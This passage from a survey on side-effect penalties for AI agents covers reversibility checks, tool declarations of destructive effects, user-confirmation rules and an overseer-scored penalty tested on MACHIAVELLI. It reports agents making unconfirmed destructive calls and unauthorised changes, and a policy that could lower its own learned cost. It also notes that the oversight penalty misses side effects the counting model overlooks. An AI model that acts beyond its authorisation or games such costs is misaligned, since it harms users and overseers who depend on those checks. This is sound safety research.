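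If the designer trains the network on a fixed set of runs and then freezes it, its scores are ordinary impact costs, and a budget on them is linear in state occupancy. If the network keeps learning from the agent's own runs, the costs change with the policy. A policy that repeatedly breaks and repairs vases would make breakage look more reversible and so lower its own cost.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a reversibility classifier for a robot that learns without anyone resetting its environment. The classifier checks whether the robot's current state is irreversible, so that the robot can call for help. Errors matter less here than they would in a hard constraint, because a false alarm wastes a person's time but does not rule out a route.

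### The state of a language-model agent

The designer of an agent that sends email and edits databases has no ready-made list of states. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks such agents create, divides the state in two. The external part consists of components that a contract names, such as ledgers, databases, messages to other people, legal commitments and permissions. The rest, including the model's reasoning, is internal.

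Under this definition, an action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for some external component relative to doing nothing (stepwise inaction) and the agent cannot reverse the change on its own within agreed limits on time and cost (reversibility). Neither condition depends on what the agent does next, so a penalty on such actions would be linear in the occupancy measure.

The definition could miss harm from actions that only read. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in situations where reading something prevents them from making a change they need to make later, and they cannot undo the read within the episode. For example, someone who has opened a competitor's sealed bid may no longer be allowed to revise their own. The bid itself is unchanged, so the read counts as a side effect only if the designer has included the right to revise among the external components. Earlier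 side-effect tests treated reads as wasted calls at worst.

An agent may also not know what state it is in. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes sending a request, the lasting change it makes to another system, and the real-world result that the task requires. If a connection fails during a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. Retrying could pay twice, and a test that checks only the final answer might pass an agent that retried and fail one that safely stopped. The flow constraints assume that the agent can observe the state, so the planner would have to replace "paid" and "not paid" with the agent's belief about which is true, which makes the state space even larger.

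### Who supplies the cost

Tool developers can supply part of it. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office where every tool has a declaration of whether it only calculates, reads, makes a correctable change or makes a destructive one. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may have read it. The declarations also cover what each tool reads and writes and whether a repeated call would duplicate the effect. A program can use them to check every run without human labels or a judge model.

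One rule is that the agent must get the user's confirmation before any destructive call. If the state records whether the user has confirmed, this rule is a zero constraint like the one on locked features.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models on examples of correct behaviour instead of imposing the rule as a constraint. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. The first model they trained made none and solved 99% of the tasks. They then tested the models on an online shop whose tools never appeared in training.

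| Version of Qwen3-4B | Shopping tasks solved | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 7 |
| After training on filtered examples | 83% | 24 |
| With declared effects shown in the tool descriptions | 84% | 19 |
| With extra examples of declining unsuitable tools | 74% | 64 |
| With further training on pairs of good and bad actions | 67% | 5 |

Training made the models more capable with unfamiliar tools but less careful. Three other small models made one or two unconfirmed destructive calls each before training, and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. Showing the declared effects helped only a little, though it raised the share of purchases made after confirmation from 32% to 50%.

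A check outside the model could block every unconfirmed destructive call in both domains, because it would apply the rule whether or not the model had learned it. However, the check would depend on accurate declarations of which calls are destructive. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, already lets developers mark tools as destructive, but these marks are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found such marks are common but too coarse to show what a call does.

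Even an accurate declaration leaves out what the user wants. A correctable change, such as the ticket update in the first section, can still be unauthorised. The test in *Task Success Is Not Enough* specifies what each user has authorised. On tasks where the request was clear but the tools contained a trap, agents still made unauthorised changes in 8.4% of runs on average, and more often when one tool's data depended on another's. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey from a few months earlier, found that none of the benchmarks it covered checked whether an agent had recorded how to reverse its action. The benchmarks could also count a payment or deletion as correct even if the information that justified it later proved out of date.

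Other models can also supply the cost. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation by replacing each auxiliary value with an overseer's score q_i(s,a). The penalty is the total difference from a cautious default action a₀:

Δ(s,a) = Σ_i | q_i(s,a) − q_i(s,a₀) |

At each step the agent chooses the action with the highest U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a), where U is its own score for the action. It then observes a loss ℓ and changes λ by η(ℓ − α), where α is the loss rate the designer will accept. With α = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ nine times as much as a step with no loss lowers it. This is the primal-dual update with a single observed loss in place of the expected cost, so the designer sets α instead of guessing the multiplier λ.

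The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for concerns such as harm and honesty. The default was the available action with the fewest violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
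|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates came close to their targets, and at 15% the agent lost no reward. But the absolute value also penalises actions that the overseers consider better than the default, and the update can respond only to detected losses. In this test, separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, so a side effect that Sonnet missed would not have raised λ.
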